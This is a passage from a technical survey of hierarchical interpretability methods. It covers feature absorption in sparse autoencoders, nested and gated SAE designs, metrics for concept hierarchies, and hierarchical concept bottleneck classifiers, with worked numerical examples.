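| Direction of "racket" | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Active for the empty court | Tennis | Tennis |
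| Active for the court with a racket | Tennis and racket | Racket only |
| Total activation with a racket | 2 | 1.41 |

In the absorbing dictionary, the racket's direction also includes "tennis", so the "tennis" feature can stay inactive when there's a racket. A TopK SAE can then use the freed place for another feature, such as the crowd, which lowers the reconstruction error. In an SAE with a penalty, the total activation falls from 2 to 1.41. The encoder can easily produce this behaviour. With weights (1, −1), the "tennis" feature's activation is 1 for the empty court and 1 − 1 = 0 for the court with a racket.

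This failure is called absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) shows it in a small language model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature was active on "she", "girl" and female names. In an SAE with 1,000 features, the matching feature was no longer active on "Lily", because a separate "Lily" feature was active instead. Anyone who relied on the general feature to find female names would miss "Lily", one of the most common names in the stories.

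Splitting is a related failure in which the general feature disappears. An SAE might have separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, but none for punctuation. The hierarchy then lacks the parent itself, rather than just the parent's links to some of its children, as in absorption.

Both problems tend to get worse as the dictionary grows, because a larger dictionary has room for more specific features. A researcher who enlarges an SAE to find more concepts may therefore lose some of the general ones. Bussmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which doubling the dictionary produced mostly variants of known concepts, and only a third of the larger SAE's features represented new ones.

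### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, change the training objective. Bussmann and colleagues put the features in a fixed order and choose several cut-off points $m$. The SAE has to reconstruct the activation from the first $m$ features alone, for every cut-off:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \Big\lVert a - b - \sum_{i \le m} z_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose "tennis" comes before the first cut-off and "racket" after it. For the court with a racket, the first group alone must approximate (1, 1). The error is (0, 1) if "tennis" is active and (1, 1) if it is inactive, giving squared errors of 1 and 2 respectively. Both dictionaries have zero error when all features are available, so the nested objective favours the hierarchical one.

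This works only if a cut-off separates the two features. If "tennis" and "racket" are in the same group, every reconstruction that can use one can also use the other, so the objective doesn't penalise absorption. A chain from "sport" to "tennis" to "tennis racket" would need each feature in a different group. The objective also favours features that reduce the error on many inputs, and a very common specific concept can do this as well as a general one.

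For their main results, Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on activations from Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, using 65,536 features and five cut-offs, the smallest at 2,048. They tested whether features for a word's first letter had gaps, such as a feature for words starting with E that does not activate on "Elephant". The absorption rate, which measures these gaps, was 0.05 with an average of 40 active features, compared with 0.49 for a similar SAE without nesting. The nested SAE explained less of the variation in the activations (70% against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

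That is strong evidence that nesting reduces absorption, at least for first letters. Spelling is a good test because the right answer is always clear, but it's very different from a hierarchy of visual concepts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also reports that these SAEs do well on a standard set of language-model tests, but that nested training doesn't fully solve their problems.

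### Nested sparsity

Another type of Matryoshka SAE keeps a single dictionary and nests the number of active features instead. It reconstructs each activation from its 64 strongest features, then from its 128 strongest, and so on up to all 6,144. The training objective adds up the reconstruction errors, giving the most weight to the reconstruction with the fewest features. Silencing "tennis" makes room for another feature when only 64 can be used, but not when all 6,144 can, so the reconstructions that use more features probably weaken the incentive for absorption.

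A third design, EWG-SAE, divides the features into separate groups rather than nested ones. It penalises activity less in small groups than in large ones, which should make the small groups' features active more often and thus more general.

### Children that can't be active alone

H-SAE builds the hierarchy into the architecture. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, start with an ordinary SAE and attach a small sub-dictionary to each of its features. If $K$ is the set of active parents, the reconstruction is

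$$\hat a = \sum_{j \in K} \Big( z_j d_j + U_j\, s_j(D_j a) \Big) .$$

The matrix $D_j$ compresses the activation vector to a few numbers, $s_j$ is a small SAE that keeps only one feature, and $U_j$ expands the result to full size. The design follows the geometry proposed by Park and colleagues, in which the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

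A child feature such as "corgi" can't be active unless its parent, "dog", is. This prevents the hard form of absorption between them, but it doesn't guarantee that the child represents a kind of dog. The small SAE always keeps its strongest feature, even if nothing in its sub-dictionary matches the image. And because its input comes from the full activation vector, a child could represent the lawn behind the dog.

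Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activation vectors from the language model Gemma 2-2B. They report better reconstruction than an ordinary SAE, with features at least as easy to interpret. Their main example is a "marriage" feature with child features for marriage, engagement and divorce. The links here lead from a topic to its aspects, since divorce is related to marriage but isn't a kind of marriage.

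The Tree SAE, from May 2026, combines gating with nested reconstruction. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, arrange the features in layers and assign each one a parent from an earlier layer, or none. A feature's activation is set to zero whenever its parent is silent:

$$z_i^* = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z^*_{\text{parent}(i)} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

As in a Matryoshka SAE, each layer of the Tree SAE and the ones before it must reconstruct the activation without the later layers. The Tree SAE also changes its parent-child links during training. At intervals, it finds children that have stopped being active and gives them new parents, favouring parents whose inputs still have large errors. Each child goes to the parent with the highest ratio of accumulated error to number of children, counting the new child. Suppose one parent has an error of 12, another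 has an error of 5, and neither has any children. The first child goes to the parent with 12, and so does the second, because 12/2 = 6 is more than 5. The third goes to the other parent, because 12/3 = 4 is less than 5.

### Subtracting one feature at a time

A matching-pursuit SAE replaces the single encoding step with a loop:

1. Find the dictionary feature whose direction best matches the activation vector.
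2. Subtract that feature's contribution.
3. Find the feature that best matches what is left, and repeat, for example 64 times.

The hierarchical dictionary encodes a court with a racket as "tennis" plus "racket", because subtracting "tennis" (1, 0) from the input (1, 1) leaves "racket" (0, 1). The remainder is always at a right angle to the feature just subtracted, which resembles the right angles between levels that Park and colleagues describe.

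But the loop doesn't favour general features. With the absorbing dictionary, "racket" matches (1, 1) better than "tennis" does (1.41 against 1), so the loop picks "racket" first. This leaves nothing to reconstruct, so "tennis" doesn't activate.

Cao and colleagues compared the designs on GPT-2 small, an older language model. The matching-pursuit SAE gave the best reconstructions but had more splitting and absorption than an ordinary TopK SAE. The Tree SAE and the Matryoshka SAE both did much better than TopK on both problems. Matching pursuit had done better in an earlier test on artificial data, where it recovered a known hierarchy that a Matryoshka SAE couldn't fully reconstruct.

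### From activations to a graph

Apart from H-SAE and the Tree SAE, these designs produce a list of features without explicit links. To get a graph, researchers check which features are active together. *CFM* scores a possible link from parent $p$ to child $c$ as

$$C_{pc} = \frac{\sum_{x:\ p \text{ and } c \text{ active}} z_c(x)}{\sum_{x:\ c \text{ active}} z_c(x)} ,$$

where $x$ runs over images or image patches. The score is the share of the child's activation that occurs while the parent is active.

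Suppose the "tennis racket" feature is active on 100 images, always with the same strength, and the "tennis" feature is active on 60 of them. The link between them scores 0.6. If the threshold is 0.9, the graph leaves out the link, although the two features are related. Absorption could explain the low score, because "tennis" may be inactive on the other 40 images even though they show tennis.

The weighting can change the result. If "tennis racket" is six times as strong on the 60 shared images as on the other 40, the score is 360/(360 + 40) = 0.9, and the link passes even though the parent is missing from 40% of the images.

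A high score doesn't guarantee a meaningful link either. A feature that is active on nearly every image would qualify as a parent of almost every other feature. Cao and colleagues found a milder case in GPT-2 small. One feature had no discernible meaning and was active on 20% of the text, but many specific features were active only when it was. Another feature, for expressions of time such as "today" and "morning", had an apparent child that responded to "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature was always active on these words, but only weakly.

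To exclude such pairs, Cao and colleagues add a condition on the features' directions. They train a probe to recognise the inputs on which the child is active. If $v$ is the probe's direction, the pair's score is

$$S = \min(v \cdot d_c,\ v \cdot d_p) ,$$

so both the child's direction $d_c$ and the parent's direction $d_p$ must resemble the child's concept. If $v$ for "racket" is (0.71, 0.71), both features in the hierarchical dictionary score 0.71. The time feature scores much lower for the political words, because its direction has little to do with them.

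The two conditions rule out different errors. The absorbing dictionary also passes the direction test, with 1 for "racket" and 0.71 for "tennis", but it fails the co-activation test because "tennis" is inactive when "racket" is active.

When Cao and colleagues required both conditions, the Tree SAE had substantially more valid pairs than the other designs. This partly tests what the Tree SAE was trained to do, since they also prove that gating and nested reconstruction together push the model towards meeting the condition on directions. Still, some of its links violated that condition, and many of its features were never active.

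### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

Grandien and colleagues tested SAE hierarchies on images. They first listed what a good hierarchy from general to specific concepts should satisfy:

| Requirement | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | People can understand each feature |
| Hierarchical abstractness | A child is more specific than its parent |
| Sibling similarity | Children of the same parent resemble one another |
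| Activation implication | If a child is active, so is its parent |
| Activation dominance | The parent is usually at least as strongly active as the child |
| Frequent refinement | An active parent usually has at least one active child |
| Conditional correlation | When a child is more strongly active, so is its parent |

Let $A_f$ be 1 if feature $f$ is active on an image and 0 if not, and let $a_f$ be the strength of its activation. Three of the measures are probabilities over the test images:

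$$\text{implication} = P(A_p = 1 \mid A_c = 1)$$

$$\text{dominance} = P(a_p \ge a_c \mid A_p = 1,\ A_c = 1)$$

$$\text{refinement} = P(\text{at least one child of } p \text{ is active} \mid A_p = 1) .$$

For example, suppose "tennis" is active on 200 images and "tennis racket" on 100, and both are active on 90. The implication score is 90/100 = 0.9. If "tennis" is at least as strong as "tennis racket" on 63 of the 90, the dominance score is 63/90 = 0.7. If the only other child of "tennis" is "tennis serve", and it is active on 60 of the other "tennis" images, the refinement score is (90 + 60)/200 = 0.75.

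The correlation measure compares how strongly the parent and its strongest child activate, across all images on which at least one child is active. The remaining scores depend on how similarly the encoder, the network that produced the activations, represents the images. A feature counts as specific if the images that activate it are very similar to one another, and as general if they vary a lot. This similarity also serves as a rough check on interpretability.

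### Mostly two levels

Grandien and colleagues compared six types of SAE: an ordinary TopK SAE, the two Matryoshka types, EWG-SAE, matching pursuit and H-SAE. They trained each type on activations from the encoders CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B, a Google model that accepts images and text. The images came from CC3M, a large collection of captioned pictures. For CLIP and DINOv2, they used 500,000 images to build the graphs and a different 500,000 to test them. Gemma-4 produces separate activations for 280 patches of every image, so they used only 50,000 images to build its graphs and 70,000 to test them.

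H-SAE already has a graph. For the other types, they applied the scoring rule from *CFM* with a threshold of 0.9, then cleaned up the result. They removed groups in which the top feature had fewer than five descendants, features with more than about 300 children, and redundant links. The table shows the CLIP graphs, averaged over three training runs:

| SAE | Features in the graph | At the third level or deeper |
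|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 2,120 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 |

Most graphs have two levels, with general features above and specific features below. H-SAE can't have more, since its design has only parents and children. Only nested sparsity regularly produced deeper chains, and Grandien and colleagues describe it as the only method with more than two levels. This slightly exaggerates the difference for DINOv2, where 12% of features in the ordinary SAE's graph were at the third level or deeper, compared with 16% for nested sparsity.

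The ordinary SAE did better than one might expect, given that its objective ignores hierarchy. About a third of its features were placed in the CLIP graph, children were mostly more specific than their parents, and siblings were similar. This is consistent with Olson and colleagues' finding of WordNet categories among ordinary SAE features in DINOv2. But the SAE's parent features were often active without any of their children, and the strengths of parents and children were poorly matched.

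In the Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries, parents and children were active together more consistently than in the ordinary SAE, but most features in the graph were general, with no clear order between parents and children. In the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity, specific features were often active together with general ones. So the low absorption that Bussmann and colleagues measured in a language model didn't guarantee a good hierarchy in image encoders. EWG-SAE was no better than the ordinary SAE and often slightly worse.

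### How deep is the deepest graph?

The extra levels from nested sparsity are less impressive than they first appear, because specificity differed clearly between the first and second levels but hardly at all below that. Many lower-level features were also nearly the same as each other. Grandien and colleagues measured this overlap by dividing the number of images on which two siblings are both active by the number on which at least one is. If two features are each active on 150 images, and both on 100, the overlap is 100/200 = 0.5. In the CLIP graph for nested sparsity, around 1,700 features, about half of the total, overlapped by more than 0.5 with their closest sibling.

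Near-duplicate features can make a graph deeper without making it more informative. If two features for "rooster" respond to almost the same images, one can count as the parent of the other because it's active whenever the other is. Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that it's hard to tell such duplicates from distinct but very similar concepts.

### A hierarchy without meaning and an SAE without a graph

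In H-SAE, parents and children were reliably active together, as its design ensures, but the children had little semantic connection to their parents. For example, one parent responded to environmental scenes and pollution, and another to kitchens and living rooms, yet some of their children responded to images with nothing obvious in common.

By the abstractness measure, almost none of H-SAE's children were more specific than their parents. But a feature counts as general on this measure if its images are dissimilar, which is also true of an incoherent feature. The children may therefore have scored as general because they were incoherent, not because H-SAE learned the hierarchy upside down. Grandien and colleagues also consider the poor quality of the child features the main problem.

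These results don't contradict those of Muchane and colleagues, who used a language model and a billion activation vectors. With CLIP and DINOv2, Grandien and colleagues had only one vector per image, and they trained on what remained of CC3M. The children may have had too little data to become meaningful, but a gate alone isn't enough to make them so.

The matching-pursuit SAE had the best reconstructions on CLIP, leaving about 6% of the variation unexplained compared with 11% to 14% for the others, but it produced an empty graph. After the loop subtracts a feature, it is less likely to select a similar one, so general and specific features are rarely active together. On Gemma-4, the matching-pursuit SAE produced a single group of features in two of three training runs.

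A rule based on similar activations rather than conditional ones did produce a graph for matching pursuit on CLIP. But the parent was active on only 12% of the images that activated the child, and the child was more specific than the parent in only 3% of links. So an SAE can reconstruct activations very well without yielding a usable hierarchy.

The differences between SAE types were mostly the same for all three encoders. Grandien and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes more from how researchers train SAEs than from the encoders' activations. A two-level graph is therefore weak evidence that a network represents only two levels. It is also weak evidence that the network represents two levels at all, since H-SAE would produce a two-level hierarchy for any network.

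### Parents that fade

A parent can remain active and still lose part of its meaning to a child. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption. Suppose a photograph's activations are (1, $s$), where $s$ is how prominent the racket is. If the direction for "racket" is (0.5, 1), it contains some of the meaning of "tennis", and the reconstruction is

$$(1, s) = (1 - 0.5s)\,(1, 0) + s\,(0.5, 1) .$$

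As $s$ increases from 0 to 1, the activation of "tennis" falls from 1 to 0.5, although every photograph contains equally strong evidence for tennis. Checking only whether "tennis" is active would not reveal this drop.

Every type of SAE that produced a CLIP graph had many groups in which the parent's activation weakened as its children's grew stronger. This soft absorption was widespread but not universal, since the average correlation was still positive. Nested training reduced hard absorption but didn't solve soft absorption. Gating doesn't solve it either, because it requires only that the parent's activation be above zero.

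Grandien and colleagues suggest that fixing both forms of absorption may require rethinking the sparsity constraints, and that a less sparse SAE with consistent activations might be more useful. But in the example above, a limit on the number of active features doesn't affect soft absorption, because both features are active with or without it. Loosening the limit might therefore not be enough. An explicit penalty for overlap between a child's direction and its parent's might help, but only if the parent and child features have already been identified.

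The measures can also give false positives. If "tennis" always has an activation of 1 and "racket" varies independently between 0 and 2, the parent is sometimes weaker than the child and their correlation is zero, although nothing has been absorbed. Grandien and colleagues give the example of an egg, where a model can be surer that it sees an egg than that a chicken laid it. They therefore judge dominance and correlation over the whole dataset, not for every image. A negative correlation is better evidence of soft absorption than a single image in which the child is stronger.

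### Swimming pools and billiards

With nested sparsity on CLIP, one general feature was "pool". Its children included swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, and billiards had two children of its own. Swimming pools and billiard tables don't look alike, and neither is a kind of the other. Grandien and colleagues attribute the grouping to CLIP's training on captions, where "pool" appears with both.

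This is a real pattern in CLIP's activations, but it's a hierarchy of words as much as of things. Increasing the "pool" feature to make the model respond to swimming pools might also make it respond to billiards. Another example has birds at the top, chickens below them, and roosters, hens and eggs below chickens. The graph links roosters and eggs to chickens in the same way, even though a rooster is a kind of chicken and an egg is something a chicken lays. It also places angels among the birds, probably because of their wings.

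Other groups are harder to explain. An automatic naming method labelled one feature "asheville", but it responded mainly to birds in the sky. Its children covered the moon, plants and birds, which appear to have little in common except that they occur in similar pictures. Most of these graphs come from whole-image activations, so two things can be linked just because they appear in the same scene. *CFM* compares image patches instead, partly to avoid linking cows to the fields they stand in.

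### What the scores can miss

Grandien and colleagues checked some of their scores on ImageNet's hierarchy, treating each class and category as a feature. The abstractness score rated the child as more specific than its parent in 94% of links. The score therefore works well when the features are clean categories, but it's less reliable when they aren't, as the H-SAE results show.

Sibling similarity has a different weakness, because it depends on which images the encoder places close together. If CLIP places billiards near swimming pools because both are called "pool", they can score as similar siblings. Measuring similarity with DINOv2, which was trained without captions, could reveal groups that depend on words.

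The way the graph is built also affects the scores. With a threshold of 0.9, a pair will usually not enter the graph if the parent is active on only 60% of the child's images. Implication scores are therefore high partly because this rule excludes most pairs with hard absorption, and the graph doesn't show how many relations are missing for this reason. Grandien and colleagues found that varying the threshold changed the size of the graphs but mostly not the ranking of the SAE types. This makes the comparison between SAE types more trustworthy, but not the absolute scores.

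Human annotations offer a more independent check. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared SAE features for CLIP and DINOv2 with attributes people had labelled in images. One attribute can match several features, so "striped belly" might match one feature for stripes and one for bellies. They then made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one, and checked whether the matched features changed as expected.

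Klotz and colleagues found that only two of the metrics they evaluated, both their own, reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones with random weights. Hierarchy scores should be held to the same test. Grandien and colleagues compare their scores with those from random choices of images, features and links, but a graph from an untrained SAE would be a stricter baseline because it would show how much structure the graph-building method produces by itself. Klotz and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but often responded less accurately to the edited images, and they recommend medium-sized dictionaries.

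Paired images like theirs could directly test a parent-child link. Researchers could add a racket to photographs of tennis matches where none is visible. In a good hierarchy, "tennis racket" would become active and "tennis" would stay at least as strong as before. Absorption would be hard if "tennis" became inactive and soft if it only weakened. Adding an object of similar size instead, such as an umbrella, would show whether the change depended on the racket or on the editing.

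## Can a classifier be built around a hierarchy?

Researchers can also build concepts, and the links between them, into the classifier itself. Most such models extend the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. A CBM first predicts a score for each concept on a fixed list, then computes its answer from those scores alone, usually as a weighted sum. Suppose a vehicle classifier uses three concepts and these two formulas:

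$$\text{ambulance} = \text{wheels} + 3 \times \text{siren}, \qquad \text{pickup} = \text{wheels} + 2 \times \text{cargo bed} .$$

For a photograph of an ambulance, the model predicts 0.9 for wheels, 0.1 for siren and 0.6 for cargo bed, so "pickup" scores 2.1 and "ambulance" only 1.2. A person who can see the siren changes the siren score to 1. This raises "ambulance" to 3.9, which makes the answer correct. Interventions therefore let users correct a CBM, as well as helping researchers test it.

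### Scores that carry more than their names

Suppose the siren score is usually 0.1 for pickups and 0.2 for tractors. Neither has a siren, but the second step can use the difference to tell them apart. Researchers call it leakage when a concept score carries information beyond the concept it is named after. If a user then correctly changes a tractor's siren score from 0.2 to 0, the classifier loses information it was using, and its answer may get worse.

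The concept embedding model (CEM) has more room for such information, because it represents each concept by a vector instead of a single score. It computes one vector $c^+$ for the concept being present and another, $c^-$, for its being absent, and mixes them according to the predicted probability $p$:

$$c = p\,c^+ + (1-p)\,c^- .$$

*Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) compared the two designs on MNIST-ADD, a task based on images of handwritten digits. When the training labels left out specific concepts such as "the first digit is 6", a CBM got 23% of the answers right and a CEM got 92%. The CEM's vectors must carry digit information that the labelled concepts don't express, so a list of its concept probabilities omits much of what its answers depend on.

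### Prototypes at each branch

An early hierarchical model used prototypes instead of named concepts. A prototype is the activation vector of a small patch from a training photograph, so a person can look at the patch and decide what it shows. Hase, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes*, arranged 15 ImageNet classes in a taxonomy that includes the path from animal to primate to capuchin, a kind of monkey. Each branching point has its own prototypes, eight for each child class. The model, HPnet, classifies a photograph like this:

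1. Run the photograph through VGG-16's convolutional layers to get one activation vector for each patch.
2. For each prototype $p$, find the closest patch vector $z$ and calculate their similarity, $\log\big(1 + 1/(\lVert z - p\rVert^2 + \epsilon)\big)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant.
3. At each branching point, use the similarities to calculate the probability of each child class.
4. Multiply the probabilities along each path.

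A squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, while a squared distance of 1 gives about 0.7. If the model assigns 0.9 to "animal", 0.8 to "primate" given "animal", and 0.7 to "capuchin" given "primate", the probability that the photograph shows a primate is 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8), and the probability that it shows a capuchin is about 0.50 (0.72 × 0.7). A class can never be more probable than its parent, because each step multiplies by a number no greater than 1.

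The explanation can also differ by level. A wheel prototype can help explain why an ambulance is classified as a vehicle, while the ambulance prototypes only have to distinguish ambulances from pickups and sports cars.

Hase and colleagues also showed the model photographs from classes it hadn't been trained on. It assigned 62.2% of them to the right broad category, compared with about 17% for random guessing. But an ordinary VGG-16 achieved 62.3% and a flat prototype model 60.2%, so the hierarchy barely helped with recognition. It did provide explanations. For example, when the model correctly classified a forklift as a vehicle, the strongest evidence came from a wheel prototype.

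A second classifier then decides whether a vehicle belongs to one of the known types. This step was right 73.7% of the time on average across the taxonomy. Hase and colleagues trained it with examples of "novel" vehicles, so the task was easier than spotting a type that nobody had anticipated. They didn't test interventions, which would be awkward because a user would first have to work out what each prototype detects.

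### Class names that unlock attributes

CLIP can score a photograph against any written concept, so nobody has to label the concepts in each image. But given an image of a whole elephant, it may score "tusks" highly even when the tusks are hidden. Panousis, Ienco and Marcos therefore score attributes on separate patches of the image in *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023).

Their model has two levels. The upper level compares the whole photograph with the class names, which serve as the high-level concepts. The lower level cuts the photograph into 16 patches and compares each one with a list of attributes. Every concept has a learned switch, which is on if the model gives the concept more than a 5% chance of being relevant. The lower level can use an attribute only if the switch is on for a class that has it. The model needs a list of attributes for each class, but no labels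 for the attributes in each photograph.

On ImageNet, this link raised the lower level's accuracy from 58.2% to 78.5%. Panousis and colleagues attribute the gain to context from the upper level. But because the upper-level concepts are class names, the set of unlocked attributes is itself a clue to the class. The lower level could use this clue regardless of what the attributes mean, which would be another form of leakage. Replacing each class's unlocked attributes with a random set of the same size would show how much their meaning matters.

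The paper evaluates the model by its accuracy and by how well its active attributes match human labels, rather than by interventions.

### Sub-concepts from broad labels

The extra information in a CEM's vectors can also be useful. Hill and colleagues developed a method called Concept Splitting to turn some of it into named concepts:

1. Train a CEM with broad labels such as "contains vegetables".
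2. Collect the vectors for this concept from all images in which the CEM predicts vegetables, and train an SAE on them. Train another SAE on the vectors from the remaining images.
3. Treat each SAE feature as a possible sub-concept, such as "contains onions", and label the images according to whether it is active.
4. Train a new model, a hierarchical CEM (HiCEM), on the broad labels and the discovered ones.

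A HiCEM calculates a parent's probability from its sub-concepts. Let $p^+$ be the probability of the most likely sub-concept that requires the parent, and $p^-$ that of the most likely one that excludes it. Then

$$p_{\text{parent}} = \tfrac12\,(p^+ + 1 - p^-) .$$

If "apples" has a probability of 0.9, "pears" has 0.2, and the most likely sub-concept that excludes fruit has 0.3, "fruit" gets ½(0.9 + (1 − 0.3)) = 0.8. This average doesn't guarantee consistency. If the excluding sub-concept had 0.95 instead, "fruit" would get only 0.475, and the model would predict apples but no fruit.

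Interventions enforce the link more strictly. If a user switches on "apples", the model also switches on "fruit". But it sets all the other fruits to zero, so switching on "apples" for a bowl of apples and pears removes the pears from the model's description.

Correcting discovered sub-concepts in a HiCEM tended to raise accuracy, though some corrections had no effect or slightly lowered it. On CUB (bird species) and PseudoKitchens (computer-generated kitchen scenes), the corrections helped more than in a flat CEM with the same sub-concepts. This is the most direct evidence that the hierarchy itself can make corrections more useful.

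### Apples, then green apples

In *Digging Deeper*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) add a third level. Their method, Multi-Level Concept Splitting, replaces the ordinary SAE with a hierarchical one inspired by H-SAE. "Contains fruit" can then split into "contains apples", and that into "contains green apples", although people labelled only "contains fruit". The researchers train a new model, the Deep-HiCEM, on the resulting tree.

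A Deep-HiCEM joins the vectors of all a parent's sub-concepts and compresses them into one vector, which can therefore represent apples and pears together. But the model calculates the parent's probability separately from those of its sub-concepts, so its predictions don't have to be consistent either.

To test the third level, the researchers made PseudoKitchens-2, which has five varieties of apple, five of potato and three of pepper. The model's task is to identify the recipe from its ingredients. The researchers used ROC-AUC to measure how well each discovered concept was predicted. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random image with the concept gets a higher score than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for varieties.

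These averages may make the discovery look more reliable than it is. The hierarchical SAE has 4,096 features with 512 sub-features each, over two million in total, for vectors of only 16 numbers. The researchers used human labels, which they had kept out of the original training, to choose the best-fitting feature for each ingredient or variety. They required a match above 0.7 and left unmatched features out of the evaluation. Someone without those labels would have to search through the features by hand.

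The recipes also provide some information about the variety. Apple crumble uses only variety 3, while salad uses only the other four. A feature that responds to flour, sugar and butter could therefore appear, to some extent, to detect variety 3.

Correcting discovered concepts often raised accuracy, but some corrections lowered it, particularly on PseudoKitchens-2. *Digging Deeper* suggests that inaccurate or biased concept labels may be responsible. For example, if a feature mixed an apple variety with other ingredients, correcting the apple would lower accuracy by also changing the evidence about the rest of the recipe.

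### Dog and Tibetan mastiff

*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes HIL-CBM, a model in which both the concepts and the classes form a hierarchy. It has two parallel branches. One uses general concepts to predict a broad category such as "dog", and the other uses specific concepts to predict a class such as "Tibetan mastiff". GPT-4 lists the concepts and, if a dataset has no broad categories, groups its classes into them. It sorted ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 61 categories. CLIP supplies the training signal for the concepts, so nobody has to label them.

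Two extra training objectives link the branches. The visual one penalises differences between heat maps of the regions that influence each branch's concepts. The semantic one trains the two class predictions to match the correct path, which discourages pairs such as "cat" and "golden retriever".

These objectives encourage consistency but don't guarantee it. The two predictions agreed for 89.6% of the bird photographs in CUB and 84.4% of ImageNet photographs. Without the semantic objective, the figures were 87.5% and 80.8%.

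Predicting only the specific class and looking up its broad category would be simpler and give perfect agreement. On ImageNet, it would also be more accurate, since the looked-up category was right for 87.8% of photographs, compared with 81.5% for the branch trained to predict categories. The separate branch may still provide a useful explanation in general terms.

Xie and colleagues show two corrections. In the first, the concept "a bell" had led the model to answer "church", and changing the concept's weights produced the right answer, "bell tower". Unlike correcting a concept score, changing the weights affects how the model classifies every later photograph. In the second, a user corrects the broad category, and the model then chooses only among the classes inside it.

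Although the researchers argue that the value of such debugging is hard to measure, their results show that correcting the category could fix at most half of the errors on ImageNet. The specific answer was wrong for 24.5% of photographs, and the category was wrong for 12.2%. In the remaining errors, the category was already right.

### Switching off electrical equipment

*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) uses the cones described earlier. Its model, HypCBM, relies on HyCoCLIP, a hyperbolic relative of CLIP whose training encourages the cones of general concepts to contain the cones of more specific ones. A language model lists the concepts, and the researchers train only the last step, from concept scores to classes.

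Suppose $\phi$ is the angle between the axis of a concept's cone and the direction from the concept to the image, and $\omega$ is half the cone's width. The concept's score is

$$a = \max\left(0,\ \eta - \frac{\phi}{\omega}\right) ,$$

where $\eta$ sets how strict the test is. With $\eta = 1.4$ and a half-width of 40°, an image at 24° scores 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8. An image at 50° is outside the cone but still scores 0.15, because $\eta$ is greater than 1.

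If a user switches off a concept, the model also switches off every concept that it counts as a descendant, so switching off "animal" should also switch off "dog". In the published example, the model classifies a photograph of a locker room as "server room". A user switches off "electrical equipment", and the model then switches off "circuit breaker" and "technical equipment" too. With made-up numbers, the correction could work like this:

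| | Evidence for "server room" | Evidence for "locker room" |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| "Electrical equipment" off (−0.9) | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| "Circuit breaker" (−0.4) and "technical equipment" (−0.3) also off | 1.0 | 1.5 |

In the real example too, the answer stays wrong if only "electrical equipment" is switched off and becomes correct if all three concepts are. One correction switches off all three, so it saves two. Uyterlinde and colleagues say that their method substantially reduces the number of corrections, but they don't report an average. They report that switching off concepts known to be absent corrected 19% more photographs than in a flat CBM.

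The example also contains a questionable link. The model places "technical equipment" under "electrical equipment", but electrical equipment is a kind of technical equipment, so "technical equipment" should be the parent.

The rule for finding descendants is very permissive. The researchers widened the cones to fit known pairs from WordNet, multiplying the half-width by $8.62\,(r - 0.09)$, where $r$ is the concept's distance from the centre. With their published settings, a general concept at $r = 0.27$ has a half-width of 70° and a multiplier of 1.55, which gives a limit of 108°. A more specific concept at $r = 0.5$ has a half-width of 30° and a multiplier of 3.5, which gives a limit of 107°. The multiplier almost exactly cancels the narrowing of the cones, and a limit above 90° includes more than half of all directions. Counting how many unrelated concepts the rule switches off would show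 whether this matters in practice.

Part of the 19% could also come from the way HypCBM scores concepts rather than from the links between them. Adding WordNet's links to the flat model didn't help, but only 101 of the 613 concepts for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, are in WordNet, and none of the most influential concepts had children there. Copying HypCBM's own links into the flat model would be a fairer comparison.

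### Accuracy against flat models

The table compares each model with a similar flat or unlinked one.

| Model | Labels or lists needed besides the classes | Test | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPnet | Class taxonomy | 15 ImageNet classes | 81.6% | 82.6% |
| Coarse-to-fine CBM, whole image | Attributes for each class | ImageNet | 76.6% | 77.4% |
| Coarse-to-fine CBM, patches | Attributes for each class | ImageNet | 58.2% | 78.5% |
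| HiCEM | Broad concept labels | ImageNet | 79% | 78% |
| Deep-HiCEM | Broad concept labels | CUB | 76% | 73% |
| HIL-CBM | Concepts and categories from GPT-4 | ImageNet | 72.0% | 75.5% |
| HypCBM | Concepts from a language model | ImageNet | 57.9% | 58.1% |

Building in a hierarchy usually doesn't reduce accuracy much, but it doesn't reliably improve it either. Giving the flat model as many concepts as HIL-CBM raised its accuracy only to 72.1%, so the number of concepts doesn't explain HIL-CBM's gain. But HIL-CBM without its two consistency objectives also reached only 72.0%, so having two levels wasn't enough alone. The full version also has a second stage of training, which readjusts the final weights without the penalty that had kept them small. The flat model didn't get this stage, which could have improved it too.

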